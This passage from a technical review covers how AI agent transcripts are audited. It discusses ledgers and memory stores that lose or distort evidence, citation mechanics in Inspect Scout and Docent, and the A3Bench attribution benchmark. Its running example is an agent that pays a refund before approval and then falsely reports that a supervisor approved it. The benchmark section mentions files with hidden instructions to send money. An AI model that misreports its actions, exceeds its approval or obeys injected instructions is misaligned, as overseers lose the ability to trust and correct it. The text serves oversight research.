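Nagarajan and colleagues checked how often ledgers preserved details from 611 successful actions that had a recipient, an amount or a file name. The narrative ledger kept that detail together with its action in 71% of cases, compared with 30% for the structured ledger, even though the latter has a section for this purpose. Most losses came from writing repeated actions as a count, such as "ten tickets booked". In the shop, "two refunds paid, one approval denied" would again not show which refund the denial concerned.

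The ledgers also often omitted who did what. In τ²-bench, the customer can also use tools, for example to switch on roaming. By an approximate count, 237 of the 300 narrative ledgers recorded at least one of the customer's actions without naming the customer. One rule forbade the agent to enable roaming. In 14 transcripts the agent had complied, but the ledger recorded that roaming was switched on without saying that the customer did it, and the reader wrongly flagged 12 of them. It flagged none of the other 247 compliant transcripts. The error entered when the ledger was written, before any question was asked, and would affect every later answer.

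Rules about what a message said were harder still. On two such rules, about private information and actions the user had not requested, the model scored 0.559 with the narrative ledger, barely above guessing, and 0.685 with the transcript. To spot a false self-report like R7, an auditor needs the wording of the message as well as the fact that the agent sent one.

The ledgers also lost evidence from transcripts of agents operating a computer, where the proof is often in a file's contents or a command's output. On 159 of these transcripts, the narrative ledger scored 0.770 and rereading scored 0.896. Nagarajan and colleagues examined twenty hidden side tasks that the 12B model had caught in the transcript but missed in the structured ledger. In eight cases the ledger lacked the evidence, and in six the reader overlooked evidence that was there. The remaining six were less clear.

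Other ways of shortening the same SHADE-Arena transcripts did much worse than a ledger. These are the scores on the single-action rules, with approximate lengths:

| Text given to the reader | Tokens | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 30,000 | .881 |
| Narrative ledger | 1,900 | .882 |
| Narrative ledger with a 1,600-token limit | up to 1,600 | .818 |
| Concise summary | up to 1,200 | .743 |
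| LLMLingua-2 compression, longer version | 5,000 | .739 |
| LLMLingua-2 compression, shorter version | 1,200 | .513 |
| Earliest tool calls only | 1,200 | .503 |

LLMLingua-2 compresses text token by token without knowing the question. At 1,200 tokens, its output was close to useless for checking rules, and even the 5,000-token version scored well below the much shorter ledger. The ledger with the 1,600-token limit lost information through truncation. Of 100 such ledgers, 62 hit the limit and 61 of those broke off mid-sentence, so the end of the run was missing. In the refund log, this would omit the denial, which is the last record.

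Invention was a smaller problem than omission in these ledgers, as far as the checks can show. A program looked up 10,060 values from the narrative ledgers in their source transcripts and found 82% of them. It found 99.8% of the email addresses and 88% of the amounts. The team checked ten of the unmatched values by hand, and all ten were mistakes by the program rather than invented values. In a separate check of ledgers from specially trained writers, 31 of 200 suspicious amounts could not be derived from the transcript.

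As Nagarajan and colleagues point out, a fact missing from the ledger is missing from every later check. Ten consistent answers from one ledger are therefore not ten independent confirmations. They inserted fixed sentences into transcripts, such as a claim that the user had approved the action in advance, and detection did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about self-reports, but they did not test an agent that tries to make the ledger's writer leave evidence out, and a few stock sentences are a weak imitation of an agent that knows about the ledger.

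### Invented and outdated memories

Commercial memory systems go further than a ledger because they keep rewriting what they store. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) measured where errors enter such systems. It used invented conversations between 20 users and an AI assistant, so its results apply to agent logs only by analogy. The conversations total about 160,000 tokens per user, and each comes with the facts a system should store, the changes it should make to old facts, and questions with known answers. GPT-4o scored the results.

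The team could inspect the stored facts of five of the six systems. At the first stage, these five captured between 15% and 74% of the facts they should have, and what they stored scored between 32% and 62% for accuracy. Updating went worse, with between 5% and 62% of the required changes made correctly. Almost all of the failures were missed updates, while wrong updates stayed below 2%. Chen and colleagues warn against reading that low figure as a strength, since a system cannot wrongly update a fact it never stored. The systems answered between 35% and 67% of the questions correctly.

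One part of the test closely resembles the refund. The assistant sometimes mentions something false about the user, and the user does not confirm it. A good memory system should ignore it. MemOS, which captured the most genuine facts, ignored only 45% of these false statements, and only 29% when the researchers padded the conversations with irrelevant text. Memobase ignored 81%, but it also captured the fewest genuine facts. A system that stores almost everything will tend to store the assistant's unsupported statements too, and R7 is a statement of that kind. (Some of the *HaluMem* researchers work for MemTensor, the company that develops MemOS.)

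These figures are already out of date for the storage stages. *MemReader* (2026) reports an extraction model that captured 96.6% of the facts in the same 160,000-token conversations and made 94.6% of the updates correctly. MemOS still gave the best answers, so better storage alone did not produce the best final result. But in *Beyond Downstream QA* (2026), another stage-by-stage test, the share of claims that went missing rose from 58% at the easiest level to 88% at the hardest, where the claims were subtle or embedded in other text. The number of stored facts rose from 9.1 to 20.7 over the same range, because the memory broke knowledge into overlapping fragments instead of updating existing entries.

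### Questions about agent transcripts

*AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested memory on real agent transcripts, which makes its results more relevant to auditors. The transcripts come from six kinds of work, including software engineering, database queries and web browsing. People with research experience in AI agents wrote 12 questions for each transcript, 2,496 in all, and the answers are stated explicitly in the transcript. Some questions are about what happened at a given step, and others are about what an action depended on or what state something was in after several changes. A language model judges the tested systems' answers.

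A later paper reran the main systems on the same questions. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, report these percentages of correct answers with two different answering models:

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | 52.6 | 62.5 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 38.5 | 28.3 |
| Embedding search | 46.6 | 44.2 |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 31.1 | 25.7 |
| AMA-Agent | 56.6 | 63.0 |
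| MESA | 65.1 | 69.4 |

Searching for similar text did worse than reading the whole transcript, and so did most of the memory systems. The original *AMA-Bench* tests also included GPT 5.2, an OpenAI model from 2025, which read the transcripts without a memory system and answered 72.3% of questions correctly. But on artificial transcripts of up to 128,000 tokens, accuracy with the whole transcript fell sharply beyond 32,000 tokens.

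AMA-Agent, the *AMA-Bench* team's own system, turns the transcript into a graph of states and the actions that connect them. When a first search seems insufficient, it can follow links in the graph or write small programs to search for keywords and count things. Without the programs and the link-following, its accuracy in the team's tests fell from 57% to 44%. The model that builds the graph keeps only what seems relevant to the agent's task and, by design, discards low-level detail such as page markup and routine error traces. This is reasonable for helping an agent finish its work, but it may discard the evidence an auditor needs, because auditors often ask about things that were not part of the task.

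Yujie Zhao and colleagues also separated the losses from writing the memory from the losses from searching it, using an artificial environment where they knew exactly which steps contained each answer. Given the raw text of those steps, the answering model was right 46% of the time. With the versions stored by the memory system MemoryBank, it was right 27% of the time when given exactly those steps and 26% when MemoryBank had to search for them, so almost all of the loss came from writing. With HippoRAG2, it was right 37% of the time when given the stored steps and 21% when the system had to search, so more was lost in searching than in writing. An auditor who sees only the final answers could not tell that MemoryBank needs a better store and HippoRAG2 a better search.

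MESA keeps five versions of every transcript (a summary, a table of facts by time, a graph, an embedding index and the raw steps) and learns which to consult for each question. The summary was the best single version, scoring 57.7%, while a search of the raw steps scored 48.2%. Using all five scored 63.7%, and using MESA's selection, usually two or three of them, scored 65.1%. In one run, MESA learned to answer database questions from the summary, the time table and the raw steps. This combination also looks good for audits, because an auditor could use the summary to find the right part of the run and the raw records to settle what happened there. However, these experiments measured only whether answers were correct, not whether they cited a record that proves them.

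### Pointers back to the records

The natural remedy is to store every fact with a pointer to the raw record behind it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends also keeping the time, the type of source, the agent that wrote the entry and how that agent changed the text, for example by summarising or inferring. Without this information, a later checker can inspect only the wording of the fact. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), the usual result in plain-text stores is that an agent credits facts to the wrong source. *MemLineage* (2026) gives a format in which each entry names its writer (the user, an agent, a tool or an outside party), lists the entries it derives from, and includes a hash of the source data and a signature.

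Pointers help most with self-reports. If F3 were labeled as coming only from the agent's own message, the answering model could report it as the agent's claim, or an auditor could set aside all facts with that label.

But a pointer shows where a fact came from, not whether it is true. *Remembering Through Change* (2026) proves that, under its conditions, following the pointers returns exactly the recorded sources, even after many updates. The paper states that this holds even if the extraction was inaccurate or the summaries are false. F3 would pass, because its pointer leads to R7.

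*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) notes that the citations a memory writer supplies may also be incomplete, covering only part of the supporting history. Its method judges each memory against both the cited records and the wider history before the memory was written. A memory that fails the first test but passes the second is sound but badly cited. The second test would probably help with F3 too, since R5 and R6 show a payment while the request was still queued. It would not include R8 if the system had stored F3 before the denial arrived.

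Omission remains the hardest problem, because no stored fact points to a record that the writer ignored. An auditor with the raw log can still list the records that no fact cites. For the refund, these are R3, R4, R5, R6 and R8, which include every tool result in the log. On a real log the list would be very long, but restricting it to results from the approval tool could make it short enough to read.

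If the system also logs every version of each entry and the rank of every search result, software can help locate an error. *MemDoctor* (2026) works backwards from an answer. It checks whether the model misused the facts it received, then whether a missing fact ranked just below the search cut-off, then whether an update damaged it, and finally whether it was stored correctly to begin with.

All of this requires that the raw records still exist and that the pointer reaches them. A citation that stops at a summary gives the auditor only another condensed text, which is also a concern with log-reading tools such as Inspect Scout and Docent. Nagarajan and colleagues advise organisations to keep the transcripts after writing ledgers and to have a person read them before any serious decision. Keeping everything can conflict with requests to delete personal data, and *Always-On Agents* describes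 this conflict as unresolved. If the shop deleted R7 at the customer's request but kept F3, the memory store would still contain a supervisor's approval, but the auditor could no longer see that the agent's own statement was the only evidence for it.

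## Inspect Scout and Docent: how two tools attach citations to answers

In both Inspect Scout and Docent, a model reads agent transcripts and answers questions about them, linking to individual messages. Scout usually puts one question to one transcript at a time. Docent runs a multi-step plan over a whole collection of runs, and later steps often use the output of earlier steps instead of the transcripts.

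The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built Scout with the software developer Meridian Labs, according to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*. Scout is open source, was first released in December 2025 and can process thousands of transcripts in parallel. The user writes a scanner, a function that takes some part of a transcript and returns a result, such as whether the agent refused its task. *Running Scout Scans*, a manual page from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, gives a sample configuration with scanners for cheating, deliberate underperformance and broken test environments.

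### The refund log in Scout

Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* describes Scout's standard model-based scanner. Scout writes out a transcript's messages, puts a label such as [M1] or [M2] in front of each, and keeps a list that connects each label to the message's permanent identifier.

Suppose the shop has loaded the refund log into Scout, and the refund policy is in the system message, the standing instructions that an agent receives before the conversation starts. With Scout's default settings, the answering model would get these labels:

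| Record | Message type | Label |
|---|---|---|
| R1: refunds above $200 need approval | system | none (left out) |
| R2: request for $240 | user | [M1] |
| R3: order total $240 | tool | [M2] |
| R4: "I will ask a supervisor" | assistant | [M3] |
| R5: approval request queued | tool | [M4] |
| R6: refund call succeeded | tool | [M5] |
| R7: "supervisor-approved and has been paid" | assistant | [M6] |
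| R8: approval request denied | tool | [M7] |

The numbering starts at R2 because, as Meridian Labs' *Custom Scanners* describes it, the counter goes up with each message that Scout writes out.

The prompt opens with a statement that the model is an expert in analysing transcripts. The labelled messages come next, between lines that mark their beginning and end. The prompt then gives an instruction to answer a yes-or-no question, followed by the question itself, "Was the refund approved before it was paid?" The model must explain its assessment and include message labels to show which messages it means. The last line of the reply must be "ANSWER: yes" or "ANSWER: no".

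A good reply would be: "The refund call succeeded in [M5] while the approval request was still queued [M4], and the request was denied in [M7]. ANSWER: no". Scout reads the verdict from the last line, looks up the labels and stores a result like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Value | False |
| Answer | no |
| Explanation | The refund call succeeded in [M5] while the approval request was still queued [M4], and the request was denied in [M7]. |
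| References | The permanent identifiers of R6, R5 and R8 |

In Scout's viewer, the auditor can click a label in the explanation and jump to the message.

A bad reply gets the same treatment. If the model writes, "The agent confirms in [M6] that a supervisor approved the refund. ANSWER: yes", Scout stores the value True and a working link to R7. The lookup guarantees that the message exists and that it is the one the model saw under that label. Scout does not check whether the message supports the sentence, and R7 is only a self-report. (A3Bench, a benchmark, measures how often systems pick the right record.)

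The labels are also temporary. In Meridian Labs' *Examples*, a scanner that searches for refusal phrases loads only the agent's own messages and numbers them from 1. On the refund log, it would label R7 as "M2", but M2 in the table above is R3. An auditor who copies labels into a report should also copy the permanent identifiers, or a reader may look up the wrong message.

### Labels without a message

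If the model had cited [M9], the lookup would find nothing, because the last label is [M7]. Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* and *Scanner API* don't specify what Scout does in that case, so a user can't assume that it rejects the answer or displays a warning.

An auditor can check this without knowing how the code behaves, because a stored result keeps the explanation and the references in separate fields. A short program can report every label in the explanation that has no matching reference. Some of these gaps will be harmless. Dubois and colleagues give a sample output that reads, "Agent initially refused at M3 but continued at M7", with no brackets, and Meridian Labs documents the lookup only for labels in brackets. Results from older versions may also lack some links, because Scout has matched labels in all fields of a result only since April 2026 (Meridian Labs, 2026).

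This check would rarely catch a model that miscounts. In a transcript of 800 messages, a label that is one too high still points to a real message unless the correct message is the last one.

When matching text is enough to answer a question, a scanner that does so avoids the problem, because ordinary code writes the reference. A search for "denied" in the refund log would return R8 with the right identifier every time. Such a search can also support a claim that the word "denied" is absent from a log, but not that no denial occurred, since it would miss a tool that returns "declined".

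Even a reference written by code may point to a message that doesn't contain the evidence. Another scanner in Meridian Labs' *Examples* searches tool results for the error "command not found" but links to the message in which the agent made the call. That suits a developer who wants to see what the agent tried. A scanner for denied approvals built the same way would send an auditor to the agent's request instead of R8, which contains the word "denied".

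### What the model did not see

The missing R1 has little effect on the question about timing, but it matters a lot if the auditor asks, "Did the agent break the shop's refund policy?" The messages the model receives show that the agent planned to ask a supervisor, so the model may guess that a rule exists, but they don't include the $200 limit. It might base its answer on what shops usually do and cite [M3] for the rule. The link would work even though [M3] doesn't state the limit. Changing `exclude_system` from true to false fixes this.

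Scout keeps tool calls, tool results and the agent's reasoning unless the user excludes them. Excluding tool use makes transcripts much shorter but would be a serious mistake in most audits. The refund log would shrink to the customer's request (R2), the agent's plan to ask a supervisor (R4) and its false statement (R7). A scanner that requests only the agent's messages would receive just R4 and R7.

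An auditor can't tell from the answer alone which settings produced it. Meridian Labs' *Workflow* explains that the results table includes the scanner's version and parameters, along with the model calls from the scan. The prompt in those calls is the best evidence of what the model was given. The table's field for the scanner's input could mislead an auditor, because it may still contain system messages that Scout removes when it writes the prompt.

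### Long transcripts: splitting and merging

If a transcript is too long for the model, Scout splits it into segments that each take up at most 80% of the model's context window, the amount of text it can accept at once. The model reads each segment separately, with the same prompt and without the other segments. With a window of one million tokens, each segment can hold up to 800,000 tokens. A run of 13 million tokens, about as long as the one Pilditch and colleagues describe, would need at least 17 segments.

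In a hypothetical run of this kind, the refund records are spread over three segments. The first ends after R5, the second contains R6 and R7, and the third contains R8. The auditor asks, "Did the agent pay a refund without approval?" The first segment has no payment, so the model answers no. The second has a payment and a message that a supervisor approved it, so a model that trusts the message also answers no. The third has a denial but no payment, so the model answers no again.

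Scout merges the answers with a function called a reducer. The `any` reducer returns yes if the answer for at least one segment is yes, `majority` returns the most common answer, and `last` returns the final one. All three return no for this refund. The breach lies in the order of R5, R6 and R8, so no rule for combining yes and no answers can recover it.

The choice of reducer can also reverse an answer. Suppose the question is again whether the refund was approved before it was paid, but the log is split into two segments, with R8 alone in the second. The model relies on R7 and answers yes for the first segment, then answers no for the second. With `any`, the final answer is yes. With `majority`, the two answers tie and the later one is used, so the final answer is no, which is correct only because the denial came last. Auditors who use `any` should at least word the question so that "yes"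 means a problem, as in "Did the agent pay while the request was queued?"

For written answers, Scout by default uses a model to merge the results from each segment. The model receives each segment's answer, value and explanation, but not the messages. Suppose the first explanation is "A supervisor approved the refund [M6]" and the second is "The approval request was denied [M7]". The model has to reconcile them and might write, "A supervisor first approved the refund [M6], but the approval was later withdrawn [M7]." That never happened, but both labels still refer to real messages because the numbering continues from one segment to the next. The merged account also sounds more complete than either explanation.

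Meridian Labs lets users write their own reducers, which receive each segment's answer and references. For an audit, a reducer that keeps all the segment answers side by side would be safer than one that resolves them into a single account, because somebody should read the messages if two segments disagree.

On a long task, an agent's software may replace the earlier conversation with a summary so that the agent can keep working. This is called compaction. By default, Scout rejoins the messages from before and after each compaction. Users can set it to take only the last part instead, which saves tokens but may leave the scanner with only a summary of the earlier events. In runs with several agents, Scout can also scan each agent's part separately, but it does not merge the results, so a question about what one agent told another may have no single result that covers both sides.

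### Docent's analysis plans

Scout's basic unit is a question about one transcript. Docent, from Transluce, is for questions about thousands of transcripts, such as why a company's agents keep paying refunds without approval. The user types the question into a coding agent such as Claude Code, which writes an analysis plan as a Python script, and Docent runs the script.

As Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains, a plan has two kinds of working step. A query step selects, groups or counts data in a restricted form of the database language SQL, called DQL. It involves no model and gives the same result every time on the same data. A reading step sends the rows from a query to a language model, with one model call per row. One of Transluce's published examples has four steps:

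| Step | Kind | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query | Selects 100 transcripts |
| 2 | Reading, 100 calls | GPT-5.4-mini writes one or two sentences on the agent's mistakes in each |
| 3 | Query | Collects the 100 summaries into one row |
| 4 | Reading, one call | GPT-5.5 sorts the summaries into 5 to 10 categories |

Only GPT-5.4-mini, the smaller model, reads the transcripts. GPT-5.5 writes the final answer from at most 200 sentences, so it can't detect a mistake that GPT-5.4-mini missed. This is a sensible way to save money when a developer wants a rough list of common faults, but in an audit it leaves the hardest part, reading the evidence, to the weaker model.

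In Docent, a plan can mark a text field in the output with `"citations": true`, which requires the model to ground that text in specific passages of its input. By default, Docent shows the model all messages, including R1 if it is one of them, but hides metadata, such as a run's score or the configuration of its task. If the shop had stored its refund limit as metadata, the model would again judge the refund without knowing the limit.

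Transluce calls the plan the user's audit trail. For each reading step, the auditor can see the full prompt, the required output format, the query that supplied the input and a table of all the results, much of which a finished report may leave out. In the example above, the query shows that the categories are based on 100 transcripts, which a reader could not tell from a sentence such as "agents most often fail by skipping approval".

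Auditors also need to check the queries when an answer claims that something never happened. Docent returns at most 10,000 rows per query. If the shop has 14,000 refund runs and the plan requests them in a single list, 4,000 will be missing, and "no agent paid after a denial" would cover only the 10,000 returned. The plan can fetch the rest in batches, but only if its author writes it that way.

Docent saves time and money by reusing the stored results of every step whose inputs and settings have not changed. Running the same plan twice therefore doesn't show whether the model would give the same answer again. To check that, an auditor has to change something, such as the model or the wording of the prompt.

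Docent can also wait for the user to approve each reading step before running it, so an auditor can correct a bad prompt before it affects many answers. Several of Transluce's sample prompts instruct the coding agent to accept the plan automatically and go straight to the report. That is convenient for exploring data, but an auditor should keep the approval step.

### A report that cites summaries

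Transluce warns that "citations only reach as far as the prompt". A step can cite only the items that the plan passed directly into it, so it cannot cite a transcript from an earlier step unless the plan also passes in that transcript.

Suppose the shop's auditor has three refund runs. Run A is the eight-record log. In the first reading step, a model summarises each run with citations, and in the second, a model reads the three summaries and writes the report.

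| Run | What the log shows | Summary from the first step |
|---|---|---|
| A | Paid while the request was queued, then denied | "A supervisor approved the refund and the agent paid it [A, R7]." |
| B | Approved, then paid | "A supervisor approved the refund [B, R5] and the agent paid it [B, R6]." |
| C | Paid with no request | "The agent paid the refund without asking for approval [C, R4]." |

The second model writes, "Agents obtained approval in two of the three cases [summary A, summary B]." It has counted the summaries correctly and cited the right ones, but the true number is one. An auditor who clicks on summary A finds a sentence that supports the claim, and has to follow a second link to see that the sentence is based on R7, the agent's self-report.

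Transluce says Docent's reports cite "every run behind each claim". In a plan like this one, the final report links to summaries, which connect to the runs through the plan. An auditor can still trace a claim back to the runs if the first step used citations. Otherwise, the links lead only to plain-text summaries, and the auditor has to open the whole run.

The plan can avoid this by giving the last step some of the original messages along with the summaries. Transluce documents a function that extracts a slice of a transcript. For example, a slice with the last five messages of run A, R4 to R8, is enough to see that the summary is wrong. Messages in a slice keep their original positions, so a citation to R8 still leads to R8 in the full transcript.

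The slice can also differ for each run. One of Transluce's examples takes the three messages on either side of the first error. The same window around the refund call in R6 would cover R3 to the end of the log, including both "queued" and "denied". In a busy system the denial might arrive 300 messages after the payment, outside the window. Querying for all results of the approval tool would then be a better way to choose what the last step reads.

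### Comparing two models on Terminal-Bench

Transluce used Docent to investigate why GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than the earlier OpenAI coding model GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Its plan first selects the tasks on which GPT-5.1 Codex scored lower on average. For each task, a model then compares one failed GPT-5.1 Codex run with the successful GPT-5 Codex runs, summarises the main ways GPT-5.1 Codex failed, and judges whether GPT-5 Codex succeeded because it avoided them.

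Pairing runs of the same task removes differences in difficulty, but choosing tasks by their scores brings in chance. If two identical models succeed half the time and attempt every task five times, the first will score lower than the second on about 38% of tasks by luck alone. A model comparing a failed run with a successful one from these tasks will always find some difference, and it can cite real messages for it.

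Transluce acknowledges part of this problem in its guidance. It warns that a model comparing two transcripts is likely to produce a difference even if the difference is not valid, and it recommends such comparisons for proposing hypotheses, not for validating them. To test a hypothesis, the auditor should have the model measure the same thing in each transcript separately and then compare the numbers. In the shop, the auditor would ask of every refund, "Did the payment come before an approval?" and use a query to count the answers by agent version. The model reading each transcript then doesn't need to know which version the auditor suspects.

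The counts also limit how much of a score gap any one failure can explain, and Transluce tells users to check this limit. Suppose one model scores 10 percentage points lower than another, and one failure occurs in 4% of its runs. Even if all of those runs would otherwise have succeeded, the failure explains only 4 of the 10 points. A report could cite that failure accurately twenty times and still be wrong to call it the main reason for the gap.

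The same guidance advises users to ask only questions the transcripts can answer, because models are more likely to invent things when the data is missing. For example, the log can't answer "Why did the supervisor deny the refund?" because it contains the denial but no reason. A model told to explain and cite might offer the $200 limit as the reason and link to R1.

### Checking the scanner and opening the links

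UK AISI advises users to check a sample of a scanner's results for accuracy after the first run. One person can do this for an objective question, such as whether the agent produced valid code. For a judgment, such as whether an output was harmful, it suggests using several people because individual reviewers may disagree or be biased.

In Scout, the user builds a validation set, a list of transcripts with the verdict that the scanner should give for each. The main score that Scout reports is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true cases that the scanner caught and the share of innocent ones that it cleared:

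$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

TP is the number of violations the scanner flagged, and FN is the number it missed. TN is the number of compliant transcripts it cleared, and FP is the number it wrongly flagged. Suppose a validation set has 20 refunds that broke the rule and 180 that did not. If the scanner flags 16 of the 20 and 18 of the 180, its balanced accuracy is (0.80 + 0.90)/2 = 0.85.

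That score doesn't measure how likely a flag is to be correct. In the validation set, 16 of the 34 flags (47%) are correct. If 1% of the shop's refunds break the rule, then in 10,000 refunds the same scanner would flag 80 of the 100 violations and 990 of the 9,900 compliant refunds, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. Scout's viewer also reports precision, the share of flags that are correct, but the validation set's figure applies to the real log only if violations are about as common there.

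The result also depends on how people choose and label the sample. If they check only the transcripts that the scanner flagged, they will find false alarms but not missed violations. Scout lets users add a label while they look at a scanner's result, which Meridian Labs describes as a natural way of working. But they then see the model's explanation before deciding, and a fluent explanation with working links may persuade them. Labelling at least part of the set from the transcript alone would guard against that.

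A validation set of this kind tests only the verdict, not the citations. A scanner that answers "no" for the refund log and cites only [M1], the customer's request, would still be scored as correct. To test the citations too, someone has to record which messages prove each verdict and compare them with the references that Scout stores. Docent makes the recording easier because its labels for human reviewers can include an explanation with citations.

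Validation reduces the risk across many answers, but an auditor who relies on a particular answer still has to read its evidence. The monitoring company Splunk offers an AI Assistant that answers questions about agents' logs and links to the runs and sessions it used. Splunk warns that the assistant can be wrong and tells users to click through to the source when an answer matters. It also advertises the assistant to product managers and business owners, who can use it without learning how to read the logs. Those users can open the links, but they may not recognise that a "queued" status in the log contradicts the sentence that cites it.

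## A3Bench: how often systems find the record behind an agent's action

A working link in Scout or Docent shows only that the cited message exists. To measure how often a model picks the right message, researchers need logs in which someone has already identified it. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) built a collection of such logs, A3Bench, in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*. Their own system found the right record for 64.5% of the test questions, compared with 60.4% for the best commercial model they tested.

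### One action, two sources

Every A3Bench question is about a single action by an agent, usually a tool call. The system under test receives the action a\*, an auditor's question q in ordinary language, and the history H = (h₁, …, h_N) of records from before the action. It must return the source, which is the record where the thing the auditor asked about first takes effect. It must also return, in order, the later records that repeat, change or apply what the source established.

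Liu and colleagues explain the need for a question with an airline agent that cancels a reservation. This is a shortened version of one such log from the benchmark:

| Step | Record |
|---|---|
| 0 | Policy: before changing a booking, list the details and obtain an explicit "yes" |
| 4 | Customer gives a user ID and the reservation number 3RK2T9 |
| 7 | Agent asks the customer to confirm the cancellation of 3RK2T9 |
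| 8 | Customer says yes |
| 9 | Action: the agent calls the cancellation tool with 3RK2T9 |

If the auditor asks which policy requirement governed the cancellation, the source is step 0, and steps 7 and 8 carry it forward. If the auditor asks where the reservation number came from, the source is step 4. (The benchmark includes only the policy question for this log, but the second answer follows from the definition.)

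Earlier work explained agents' actions without using a question. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) tested its method on eight runs its authors had constructed. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) annotated more than 1,300 runs and assigned each action one primary component, sometimes with a chain of further components. They argue that annotators would be less consistent if they had to list several equal causes. That is a fair reason, but with only one primary component per action, an auditor who wanted to trace the reservation number could receive the confirmation policy, which answers a different question.

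### The 1,396 questions

| Type | Questions | Example | Source in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy basis | 354 | Which requirement governed the cancellation? | The clause on explicit confirmation |
| Origin of a parameter | 355 | Which step first established the ZIP code 77242? | The order lookup that returned it |
| Spread of a failure | 345 | Why did the agent look up the customer's email again? | The first lookup, with a wrong address |
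| Unsafe behaviour | 342 | Why did the agent send this money? | A file with a hidden instruction to send it |

The first three types use runs from τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark also used in the ledger experiments. The unsafe actions come from AgentDojo, which tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in material such as files. The agent used GPT-4.1 in the runs behind 1,141 of the questions and Qwen3.5-9B in the rest. The logs are short. In the GPT-4.1 part, the median question has 23 earlier steps and 19 steps irrelevant to the answer.

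GPT-5.6 drafted the annotations, and people reviewed them. Two experienced reviewers then checked whether the sources were correct. They agreed on 106 of the 109 questions that both had checked (97.2%). Judging a proposed source is easier than finding one in a raw log, so two people searching the log independently might agree less often.

Across the whole benchmark, at least one reviewer flagged 246 questions (17.6%). Liu and colleagues report that reviewers raised every flag because another source was also plausible, not because of a clear mistake. The reviewers discussed these cases and agreed on one source for each.

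The repeated email lookup is an example of this ambiguity. The customer gave a wrong address in step 4, the agent looked it up in step 5, and the tool returned "User not found" in step 6. The benchmark counts step 5 as the source, but an auditor could reasonably start with the customer's mistake in step 4. The refund log is similarly ambiguous because the $240 appears in both the customer's request (R2) and the shop's order record (R3).

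### Scoring the records with a small model

Outsiders can use many agents' models only through a paid interface and can't inspect their internal calculations. Liu and colleagues therefore run the log through a small open model, the proxy, instead of the agent's model.

Software first writes an alternative to the agent's action, using a template for the type of question the auditor asked. For a question about the reservation number, the alternative is to act without committing to that number. For a question about the policy, the alternative is to put off the cancellation and continue to meet the policy's conditions.

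The proxy reads the history, followed by a choice between the alternative, labelled A, and the agent's real action, labelled B. It doesn't have to write an answer. The software reads the scores that the proxy gives to "A" and "B" as the next word and subtracts one from the other, which gives a margin in favour of the real action. A model may prefer one letter for no good reason, so the software repeats this with the labels swapped and averages the two margins:

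$$J=\frac{M_1+M_2}{2}$$

Next, the software calculates how sensitive J is to each token in the history. A token enters the model as a list of numbers, eᵢ. The gradient gives the rate at which J would change if each of those numbers changed slightly, and the token's sensitivity is the sum of the absolute values:

$$g_i=\lVert\nabla_{e_i}J\rVert_1$$

Some tokens score highly only because they are part of the log's formatting or sentence structure. To correct for this, the software measures Rᵢ, the cosine similarity between the token's numbers and the average for the words in the question. It leaves out generic question words such as "which", "user" and "policy". Each token then gets the weight

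$$w_i=g_i\,e^{R_i/\tau}$$

The constant τ sets how much the question affects the tokens' weights. If two tokens have the same sensitivity but one's similarity is 0.2 higher, that token gets about 7.4 times the weight of the other when τ = 0.1, but only 1.2 times when τ = 1. Liu and colleagues chose τ separately for each proxy, using questions that they kept out of the final test.

The score of a record hⱼ is the sum of its tokens' weights divided by the square root of the number of tokens, nⱼ:

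$$\sigma_q(h_j)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_j}}\sum_{i\in h_j}w_i$$

A record's score is the sum of its token weights divided by the square root of its number of tokens, because a plain sum would favour long records and an average would favour short ones. For example, a record with 100 tokens of weight 1 has a sum of 100, an average of 1 and a score of 100/10 = 10. A record with 4 tokens of weight 4 has a sum of 16, an average of 4 and a score of 16/2 = 8.

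This procedure runs the proxy forward twice and backward once, however many records the log has. An older method removes one record at a time and measures how much less likely the agent's action becomes, which took about 41 forward runs per question. With Granite 3.3-2B as the proxy, the new method ranked the right source first for 57.3% of questions and the older one for 32.5%. With Qwen3.5-2B, the older method did better, at 45.2% against 37.8% for the new one. The older method was at a disadvantage throughout because it did not receive the auditor's question.

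Liu and colleagues tested whether the rankings depend on the question by changing the question in 40 runs while keeping the action the same. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the correct source ranks first, 1/2 when it ranks second, 1/3 when it ranks third, and so on. Rankings for the original questions scored 0.671. Rankings for a vague question about the action's source scored 0.510, and those for a valid question of another type scored 0.355 against the original source. The rankings for the other type of question scored 0.695 when compared with the correct sources for those questions. This is good evidence that the method's rankings depend on the question as well as the action.

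### Three proxies and a resolver

The full system uses three proxies (Qwen3.5-2B, Granite 3.3-2B and SmolLM3-3B). If all three rank the same record first, the system returns it as the source. This happened for 38% of the test questions, and the record was correct in 77% of those cases.

If the proxies disagree, the software gives the top three records from each to a fourth model, the resolver (Qwen3.5-4B), along with the question, the action and the history. The resolver has to pick one of these records, and it picked the right one in 57% of the disagreements. The right record was among the options in 80% of the disagreements, so even a perfect resolver would have raised the whole system's accuracy to only about 79%.

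The software selects the later records only from those between the chosen source and the action. It adds up each record's ranks from the three proxies, keeps at most four records with the best totals and sorts them by time. Choosing the wrong source can therefore also exclude part of the correct chain.

### Results on the held-out questions

The main test used 1,041 of the questions about GPT-4.1 runs, after Liu and colleagues had set aside 100 for choosing settings. The commercial models read the whole history in a single prompt and returned a source and a list of later records. In the table, "later records" is the average F1 score for that list. Wrong records and missing records both lower the score. "Exact chain" is the share of questions for which the system returned all the correct later records and no others.

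| System | Source correct | Later records (F1) | Exact chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three proxies and resolver | 64.5% | 67.5% | 29.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.4% | 68.6% | 30.1% |
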